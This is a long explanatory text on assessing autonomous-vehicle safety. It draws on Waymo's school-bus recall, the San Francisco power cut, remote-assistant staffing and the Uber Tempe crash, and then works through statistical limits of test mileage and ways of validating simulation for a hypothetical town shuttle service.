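In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, extended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's own account, the company's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.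 With the new release, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

A change in one part of the software had led to a dangerous decision in another, unchanged part. The cars had also detected the buses, so this was the kind of failure in the first row of the shuttle table. A change-impact analysis that traced the predictions to everything that used them might have found the problem before release. NHTSA's documents don't show what analysis Waymo did.

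The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. On the same day in Atlanta, a robotaxi stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Atlanta incident on 17 October, after a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

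By then Waymo's engineers were investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often, and they identified the fault in October. The company decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the update. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

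The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and, according to the trade publication The Robot Report, asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading. Stopping at those times would have narrowed the operating domain to hours when the fault could do little harm. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done this or planned to. At least one Waymo car was still driving in Austin at 7:55 on a school morning in January 2026.

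That car also passed a school bus, but for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. The empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

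The December recall had corrected how the car's software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, and that correction may have worked as intended. In the January incident, a person gave a wrong answer, which no change to that part of the software could have prevented. An assessor who had accepted the claim "the cars stay stopped for school buses" because of the software fix would have missed that the claim also depended on people answering correctly.

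NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 after finding that most of the school bus incidents it had counted came after Waymo's software fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply could both be true, because most of the incidents after the fix may have happened before March, or the police may not have seen them.

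Neither statement gives the rate, which depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. In a hypothetical case, a fleet illegally passes 10 buses in 1,000 encounters before a fix and 15 in 6,000 encounters after it. Most of the violations come after the fix, even though it cut the rate by three quarters. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo.

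NHTSA had asked for the missing figure a year earlier. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the operating domain in each area, and whether its approach to school buses varied between areas. NHTSA also asked for the exact software version involved in every incident. It requested all relevant design changes since March 2020, with the version before and after each one, and any that Waymo might introduce in the next 120 days. An assessor could ask the shuttle operator nearly the same questions.

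The case also bears on the choice of acceptance criterion. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying, when the company announced the recall, that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The school-bus fault could not have been detected from that average. Comparing the cars with human drivers in this one situation might not help much either, given how many people drove past the bus in Austin. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided to go ahead with the recall.

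### Noticing when the finding no longer holds

Waymo found its fault partly because it was monitoring how often its cars passed school buses. In a safety case, a measurement like this is called a safety performance indicator if it has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

The count of dangerous events is one of the least useful indicators for the shuttles, although it is the most obvious. Suppose a food market opens in town A and the number of crowds rises from 100 to 500 a month. The risk triples, to 0.06 dangerous events a month, but the operator would still wait an average of nearly 17 months for the first one. If it counted crowds instead, with a threshold of 150 a month, it would detect the change within the first month. Indicators that check assumptions therefore give earlier warning than indicators that count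 harm, but a service needs both in case it is checking the wrong assumptions.

The operator and the assessor should agree in advance what will trigger a reassessment, because an operator with a full timetable will usually want to postpone it.

| Trigger | Example on the shuttles | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A change to software or equipment | A new laser scanner | Claims about detection, and every rule that uses its output |
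| An indicator crosses its threshold | More than 150 crowds in a month | The estimated risk in this town |
| A new place or new hours | An evening service past the pubs | The list of scenarios |
| An incident that the safety case did not foresee | A shuttle follows a carnival procession | The analysis of hazards |
| A change in the people or their duties | One remote assistant at weekends | Claims about how quickly someone answers |

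After a reassessment, the operator issues an updated safety case, and the assessor states which release, routes, hours and staffing the new opinion covers. Habli and colleagues say a safety case should evolve with evidence of how the system performs in practice. That evidence accumulates even when nothing triggers a reassessment, so the opinion should also have an expiry date.

A reassessment can take months, and the operator has to decide what the vehicles will do in the meantime. One option is to shrink the operating domain, as Waymo did in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected possible deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy. The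 change took hours, compared with eight weeks for the school-bus fix.

Lifting a restriction enlarges the operating domain, so it needs the same evidence as a move to a new town. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone recall earlier in 2026 while it developed a remedy. Its cars were back on freeways by the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo then withdrew from freeways throughout the country. If the shuttle operator wants to go back to 30 km/h on the wet cobbles, the assessor should ask to see the braking tests first.

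## Assessing the people and organisations that safety depends on

The shuttle operator claims that a remote assistant will step in to deal with many of the hazards. This claim needs evidence, because it holds only if an assistant responds in time, the response is right, and the shuttle stays safe until the response arrives.

The school bus incident in Austin showed that a remote assistant can give a wrong answer. All seven American developers investigated in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff think the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and they seem to be right. A car can refuse to follow a suggested path into a cyclist that its sensors have detected, but it has much less information for rejecting a wrong answer to a question its own software couldn't settle. Koopman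 (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination.

Developers also have to show what the vehicle does while it waits for an assistant. In a letter to Markey, Aurora (2026) describes a requirement that its driverless trucks stay safe even if no assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle that stops in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. A shuttle that stops on a narrow street is unlikely to cause a high-speed crash, but it could block an ambulance.

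### What the assessor examines

Designers often overlook the operators, crew and users of an autonomous system, as Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues noted in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023). An assessor can use a list of subjects to avoid doing the same:

| Subject | What the assessor asks about the shuttles |
|---|---|
| Tasks | What do the assistants do besides answering shuttles, such as calming passengers? |
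| Workload | How many requests arrive in the busiest ten minutes, and how long does each take? |
| Training | Have the assistants practised rare requests as well as parked vans? |
| Time to respond | How long do the slowest answers take, and where do the shuttles wait? |
| Communication failure | What happens if all 20 shuttles lose the mobile network at once? |
| Maintenance | Who checks a sensor after a technician has replaced it? |
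| Emergency services | Can fire crews move a shuttle, and does anyone answer when they phone? |
| Contractors | Which of these jobs do other firms do, and do their staff report mistakes to the operator? |
| Authority to stop | Can the person on duty at ten at night suspend the service without asking a manager? |

In their letters to Markey, Aurora says its assistants work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla says its assistants typically do seven and a half hours of active work. Either arrangement might be safe, but a rota doesn't show whether people make more mistakes towards the end of a shift, so an assessor might press for more evidence. The shuttle operator could check by sorting its assistants' errors by hour of the shift.

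Waymo says in its letter that it measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and that it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, until the assistant has retrained. Together, these practices could encourage assistants to hurry and discourage them from admitting errors. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) describes a "just culture", which encourages staff to report incidents without fear of blame. An assessor can get some idea of the culture by asking how many mistakes the assistants reported themselves and how many their supervisors discovered. If supervisors discovered nearly all of them, the assistants may be afraid to speak up.

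About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where Waymo and outside contractors jointly supervise them. Markey's office objects partly because signals take about 250 milliseconds to get there one way, compared with 150 within the United States. For an assistant who needs several seconds to study a scene, the extra tenth of a second probably matters little. It seems more important to know whether a contractor's employee who keeps getting the same strange request can reach an engineer who will investigate it.

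Assistants may also have jobs that the staffing plan leaves out. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo has a separate senior team for collisions, but the shuttle operator has two assistants in total. If one spends 15 minutes on the phone to the ambulance service, the other has to look after the remaining shuttles alone.

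### Methods for studying the work

Technical projects, even in safety research, tend to neglect the people and organisations that safety depends on. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects supported by a University of York programme, including work on ships, ambulances, farm robots and road vehicles. Only one project used a method for understanding the wider socio-technical system around the technology. Some of the other teams described their projects as human-centred because people would use the product.

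Preston and colleagues judged with hindsight that several of the other 21 projects could have benefited from a broader study, but the review does not show that any of them missed anything dangerous. They also say that no one has yet developed a framework for human-centred assurance, so for now an assessor has to combine existing methods.

The exception was a project on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people, then organised their findings using a model called SEIPS, which has six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. They also drew a "people map" of users and other stakeholders. A people map for the shuttles would include the council's traffic-signal engineers, who would probably be the first to know about a power cut but might not have the control room's phone number.

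Site visits should cover ordinary and difficult shifts. TÜV SÜD's auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres. On the shuttle project, the assessor could sit beside the assistants on a quiet morning and again when the schools close. People tend to follow the rules more carefully when watched, so the assessor should also study recordings of shifts that nobody observed.

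Interviews work best when the assessor asks about particular events. "When did you last have three shuttles waiting?" usually gets a more useful answer than "Do you follow the procedure?" Cleaners, technicians and fire crews may know about problems that nobody reports to the control room.

In a task analysis, the assessor breaks a job into steps and asks what a person needs for each one. To help a shuttle past a parked van, an assistant has to notice the request, find the shuttle on the map, look at the cameras, judge whether the opposite lane is clear, send the advice and watch the shuttle pass. If the van blocks the only camera that shows the opposite lane, even a well-trained assistant cannot reliably judge whether the lane is clear.

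The assessor then compares the written procedure with what staff actually do. Suppose the procedure tells assistants to check all four cameras, which takes at least 40 seconds, but the log shows that a third of the answers went out within 15 seconds. The assistants must have skipped some of the checks. They may have been careless or have learned that checking every camera leaves other shuttles stranded. The assessor has to find out which, because retraining the assistants would make the second problem worse.

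Even a sensible procedure can become harder to follow as jobs change. Preston and colleagues describe crews who now supervise several automated ships remotely and risk losing skills, becoming overloaded, and having a poor sense of what is happening around each ship. The shuttle assistants could have a similar problem if the software gets better at everyday situations, because they would have less practice before a difficult request arrives.

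Three of the York projects used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a more formal method. The analyst starts with the accidents to avoid, then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For the shuttles, the council sets conditions for the operator, the operator's manager instructs the assistants, the assistants advise the driving software, and the software controls the brakes. Commands go down this structure, and information about what happened comes back up.

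The analyst then asks how each command could lead to harm:

| How a command can be unsafe | "You may pass the parked van" | "Suspend the service" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The shuttle blocks an ambulance | Shuttles keep driving into a flooded street |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | A cyclist is coming the other way | Shuttles stop across junctions |
| It comes at the wrong time | The assistant saw the street before a child stepped out | The manager waits until most of the fleet is stuck |
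| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The permission still applies after the van has moved and people are crossing | The service restarts while the traffic signals are still dark |

For each entry, the analyst looks for possible causes. An assistant might approve a dangerous manoeuvre because the video froze with no on-screen warning. The operator could then require the software to reject advice based on a picture more than a second or two old. The analysis produces testable requirements, but it doesn't show how often anything will go wrong or how many assistants the operator needs.

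### How many assistants are enough

If each of the 20 shuttles sends one request for help an hour and each request takes three minutes to handle, the requests add up to 60 minutes of work an hour. Two assistants sharing that work equally would each be busy half the time.

This is less comfortable than it looks because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, roughly three in ten will come when both assistants are busy. When one assistant takes a lunch break, the other has an hour's work to do every hour and no time to clear a queue.

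If the town's traffic signals fail and each shuttle needs help six times an hour, the work rises to 360 minutes an hour, enough to keep six assistants continuously busy. The two on duty can answer only 40 requests an hour between them, so each shuttle gets help once every half hour. It spends about 7 minutes driving, 3 minutes getting help and 20 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 13 of the 20 shuttles are waiting for help.

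At that rate, two assistants can support only six shuttles. The operator would have to park the other 14, bring in four more assistants within minutes, or reduce the number or length of the requests. Zoox writes in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, cuts the number of available robotaxis, brings in more assistants or transfers requests to another centre.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs need evidence. If each request took 30 seconds instead of three minutes, one assistant could handle even the requests made during the power cut. The assessor should therefore take the number and length of requests from the operator's logs, including those from its worst days. Outsiders can't do this for the American services, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene.

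Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, but its letter to Markey allows a rough estimate. With about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, there is roughly one for every 43. The shuttles have one for every ten, but that doesn't mean they are better staffed, because Waymo says its requests typically take only seconds. If each of the 43 vehicles needed help once an hour for 20 seconds, their assistant would have about 14 minutes of work an hour. At the shuttles' three minutes per request, the same assistant would have more than two hours of work an hour.

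### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic signals. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area, according to the company's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that regulates passenger services (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

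For the first few hours they seemed to work again, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic as well as stops at dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That can't be right if only 829 operated in the area, so SFCTA probably counted stops as vehicles.

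SFCTA's account adds important evidence about how the cars affected emergency crews. In its filing, Waymo said it could not speculate about the crews' experience, and mentioned two cars that they had to move. At a city hearing in March, officials said that a Waymo car had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that cars had blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. An assessor who relied on the operator's records would have missed this, so the shuttle assessor should interview the fire and ambulance services.

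The emergency services also struggled to reach the company. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The city's emergency management director counted 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's own buildings had lost power too, and by about 3 pm it was returning some cars to the depot. The outage that caused the requests was therefore also disrupting the organisation that had to respond.

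Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars have more information and need to send fewer requests. These changes address the cause that Waymo identified. The company told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking, which is hard to reconcile with the delayed ambulance.

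According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", and apparently not a software failure in the cars. Each car's request was reasonable by itself, and a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. The problem arose because many cars sent the same request at once. An assessor should therefore look for any event that could make much of the fleet request help at the same time, and check whether that event could also disable the assistants, their network or the roads that recovery crews use.

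Events other than power cuts can also strand robotaxis. In July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, flooded streets stopped several more, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). An alert about dark traffic signals would not have helped in either case.

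The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith points out that a poor system for sorting and queuing requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. If the shuttle assistants answer strictly in the order requests arrive, they may spend three minutes on a shuttle that can't move until they have helped the one in front.

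The operator can test much of this before a real emergency. On a quiet Sunday, it could have all 20 shuttles send requests for help within ten minutes, while a fire officer phones the control room. The assessor would time the responses and note whom the assistants helped first.

The exercise should also test who stops the service. Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the surge began. A similar delay would leave most of the shuttle fleet stuck, so the operator might decide beforehand that the assistant on duty must suspend new trips as soon as five shuttles are waiting. A regulator can also order a stop, but only within its own territory. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company itself decided to withdraw from freeways outside California.

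### The crash in Tempe

An earlier accident shows that many organisations can contribute to what looks like one person's mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

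Fortune (2019) reported that the driver was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see the pedestrian in time. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues went through NTSB's findings and asked whose role each one concerned. These are the findings they listed as contributing to the crash:

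| Role | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Safety driver | Did not pay attention to the road |
| Uber | Analysed risks too little, suppressed braking, switched off the car's original automatic braking, removed the second driver, failed to monitor the remaining driver's attention, and lacked a safety culture |
| Pedestrian | Crossed where she should not have |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Provided too little oversight at state and federal level, including of autonomous vehicles in particular |

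Six of the eleven contributions belong to Uber and one to the safety driver. These counts don't measure blame, because one contribution may have mattered far more than another, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues don't weigh them. Despite Uber's larger share, only the driver was facing legal action when the analysis appeared in 2023. Uber had settled privately with the victim's family, so no court tested its liability.

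Uber told NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Even if that is true, better software would not have revealed that a driver was watching videos. In one of its recommendations, which NHTSA (2020) quoted in its reply, NTSB addressed the gap in oversight by asking the regulator to impose requirements on companies that test such systems.

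Ryan Conmy and colleagues also tried to represent the crash in a bow-tie diagram, a common engineering tool that shows the barriers between a threat and an accident. The diagram included the detector, the brakes and the safety driver, but left out the regulators and the directors who were pressing for results. It also left out the second driver, because engineers don't usually draw barriers that no longer exist.

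An assessor of the shuttles should therefore compare the current staffing with earlier versions and ask why each post was removed. Uber had redesigned its controls to make the work easier for one person, but that person then had to do the monitoring that two people had shared. If the shuttle operator wants to save money by having one assistant at weekends, it should repeat the staffing calculation and the Sunday exercise with one assistant before changing the rota.

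## Weighing test mileage, simulation and evidence about machine learning

An exercise in the control room produces a few pages of results. Most of the other evidence in the shuttles' safety case, such as kilometres driven, simulated encounters and test images for the pedestrian detector, comes in far larger quantities. Its volume can make it look more convincing than it is.

Suppose the developer reports 2 million km of driverless operation without a serious injury. The assessor would ask four questions about this figure, and would ask the same of a simulation or an image test:

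- Is it relevant? If shuttles drove 1.5 million of those kilometres around an airport car park, only 500,000 km resemble the town service.
- Does it match the version in use? If all but 60,000 km of the town driving used older software, the current release has only 60,000 km behind it.
- Did anyone independent produce or check it? The developer may have decided which injuries counted as serious, so the assessor might compare its list with police and hospital records.
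- Is there enough of it? The fleet covers 60,000 km in 20 days.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about machine learning for a British defence laboratory, separate the claim that a piece of evidence demonstrates something from the claim that the evidence is trustworthy, and both need support. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that evidence about evidence could get "horribly recursive", so the assessor has to stop somewhere. It seems reasonable, for example, to accept the shuttles' odometer readings after quickly comparing them with the length of the routes.

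### How far a clean record goes

Simple mathematics can show whether there is enough mileage. If serious injuries happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). The assessor then finds the highest λ that would still give a clean record at least a 5% chance, the conventional threshold. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. So after n kilometres with no serious injuries, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

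The developer's 2 million km give an upper limit of one serious injury per 670,000 km. The 60,000 km that pass the tests of relevance and version give a limit of one per 20,000 km, a distance the fleet would cover in a week. Because the rule gives a limit and not an estimate, the clean record is compatible with any rate from no serious injuries to one every week.

To show that the shuttles seriously injure fewer than one person per 10 million km, the operator needs to drive them 30 million km without a serious injury. At 3,000 km a day, that takes about 27 years. A single serious injury, even one that was plainly bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 47 million km, or 43 years.

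A clean first year shows only, with 95% confidence, that the fleet causes fewer than about three serious injuries a year.

Claims about deaths require even more driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the same formula for a target of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles, half of its human baseline, and calculates a requirement of 844 million failure-free miles. That total includes a safety factor of two, but almost no developer could drive even the 422 million miles required without it.

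### What updates and changing conditions do to the sum

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, but a software update, winter, a new route or a food market can change it. If the developer releases new software every month and the assessor counts only the current release, the counted mileage never exceeds about 90,000 km, and a month without a serious injury gives an upper limit of one every ten days. Discarding all the older mileage is probably too strict, because most releases change little, but keeping all of it means assuming that no release ever increased the rate.

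*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) looks for a defensible position between these extremes. It combines evidence from before a change with weighted evidence from after it, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and so reduces the new driving required. The assessor still has to go back to the change-impact analysis to judge how relevant the old driving is.

The formula also assumes that each kilometre is an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this. The doubt is serious for the shuttles, which pass the same shops dozens of times a day. If a shuttle has passed the bakery safely 5,000 times in dry weather, the next dry pass adds very little evidence, and 30 million km of such driving could provide much less evidence than 30 million independent kilometres would.

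The assessor can use other knowledge to reduce the test mileage needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to one modest statement about the system before road testing, then assumes the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with it.

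For example, the development evidence might justify 90% confidence that the shuttles seriously injure no more than one person per 100 million km. The pessimistic reading is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly that and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit of one per 10 million km. Each kilometre without a serious injury makes the higher rate less likely. To reach 95% confidence that the shuttles meet the limit, the operator needs 8.3 million such kilometres, which takes under eight years instead of 27.

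With 50% confidence at the start, however, the same calculation requires 33 million km, slightly more than the rule of three does. The saving depends entirely on having strong evidence before the road tests, which machine learning makes harder to get. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares classical and Bayesian calculations for fatal accidents and finds the required mileage prohibitive under all of them. An assessor should therefore reject any safety case for a small fleet that rests mainly on its mileage.

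### What the largest fleet's record can support

Waymo's fleet is large enough to produce statistics on injuries. Waymo reports that the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The shuttles would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

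Some of the figures for individual cities rest on much less driving. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three of them, meaning that it had none, and the rule of three shows how differently those results should be read:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
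| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The upper limit is far below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record.

A fair comparison with human drivers requires more than crashes per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that raw incident reports show what has happened, but judging performance also requires knowing how much opportunity there was for incidents to occur. It cites the RAVE checklist, a set of research practices for such comparisons, which calls for aligning crash outcomes and mileage and accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions.

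A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, the American average is 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

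Under-reporting biases the comparison the other way, in favour of human drivers. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, but American rules require robotaxi companies to report theirs. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the adjustment.

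The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (2026), in which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Overall, there were 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

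This is valuable support because Waymo did not choose which crashes counted. But it is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows why the descriptions matter. Jang used a language model to classify them. In 512 crashes, another field of the report named a police agency. In 237 of those, the description never mentioned the police, and the model classified the crash as not worth reporting to them.

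If Teoh and colleagues missed crashes for the same reason, they overstated the reduction. But they counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, and it seems unlikely that they missed the roughly 136 crashes it would take to erase the difference.

Jang found other ways to misread the federal data. Waymo and Cruise, a former rival, recorded driverless operation differently, so an obvious search for driverless crashes in 2021–2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company. Companies also often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving by itself, even when the damage is light. An analyst who treats every tow as a sign of a severe crash will find a large excess of reversing accidents, which disappears when only tows of the other party's vehicle are counted.

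Empty cars are a further problem because they have nobody inside to get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in the share of crashes that caused injury, not in the number of crashes. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is on board, show a similar reduction of 82%. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the benefit, though they probably explain some of it.

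An assessor could accept that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers in the same cities. The data support a much weaker conclusion about deaths. At the human baseline of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, only about four deaths would be expected over Waymo's total mileage, and the company says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. Its main comparison also covers only cities without appreciable snow and excludes freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the period IIHS studied, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

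Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few for each. The result describes several years of driving, and a dangerous fault in the newest release would barely change it. Waymo accepts that its crash record does not establish whether a release is safe enough, and uses its safety case for that decision.

Other developers can't use the result as evidence that their own vehicles are safe. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. If the shuttle developer's safety case cites Waymo's record as evidence that driverless vehicles are safe, the assessor should give that record no weight, because the shuttles have different sensors and software and carry standing passengers.

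### Judging a simulation

A developer that cannot drive 30 million km can simulate that distance in a few days. The rule of three would then give a low upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit would apply only to the simulated town, where pedestrians behave in ways a programmer thought of.

Simulation is more useful for scenario-based testing, in which developers test particular situations instead of accumulating distance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to estimate risk from the results. For each scenario, the developer multiplies its frequency, the probability that it ends in a crash, and the severity of the consequences. The developer then adds these products to get the total risk.

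Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a shuttle once every 2,000 km, the simulated shuttle hits one such cyclist in 50,000, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. The scenario then contributes one serious injury per billion kilometres. If cyclists on the town's main street swerve every 200 km, the risk is ten times higher, even if the simulator is perfect. The assessor therefore has to check the counts of swerving cyclists as carefully as the software.

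Coverage is harder to establish, since nobody can list every scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that connect separate scenario databases so that developers can search them together. These searches will help with situations that have happened elsewhere, but a database of motorway traffic will not contain the town's carnival. Op den Camp and de Gelder also recommend testing both common and difficult scenarios. A developer that tests only emergencies could miss faults in ordinary driving, such as a shuttle braking sharply for pigeons.

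The international standard ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) lists frequency, criticality and complexity among the criteria for evaluating scenarios. It also requires each test case to state its objective, inputs, steps and expected result. The assessor should check that the developer wrote down the expected result before the run, because otherwise the developer could easily decide afterwards that stopping 20 cm from a pedestrian was a pass.

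ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes the skill of building a simulation model as removing complexity that doesn't matter for the model's purpose while keeping the rest realistic enough. Only a comparison with real experiments can confirm that the modellers have done this. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* reports work that compared virtual results with physical tests at Transport Canada's test centre.

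On the shuttle project, the assessor might choose 40 simulated emergency stops and ask the developer to repeat them on a track. If the real shuttle needs an average of 0.4 metres more to stop than the simulated one, and 1.1 metres more at worst, simulated passes with less than 1.1 metres to spare should count as unresolved. If the developer ran 100,000 simulated stops and 3,000 passed by less than that, the safety case has 3,000 unresolved results, probably concentrated in a few scenarios that should get their own track tests.

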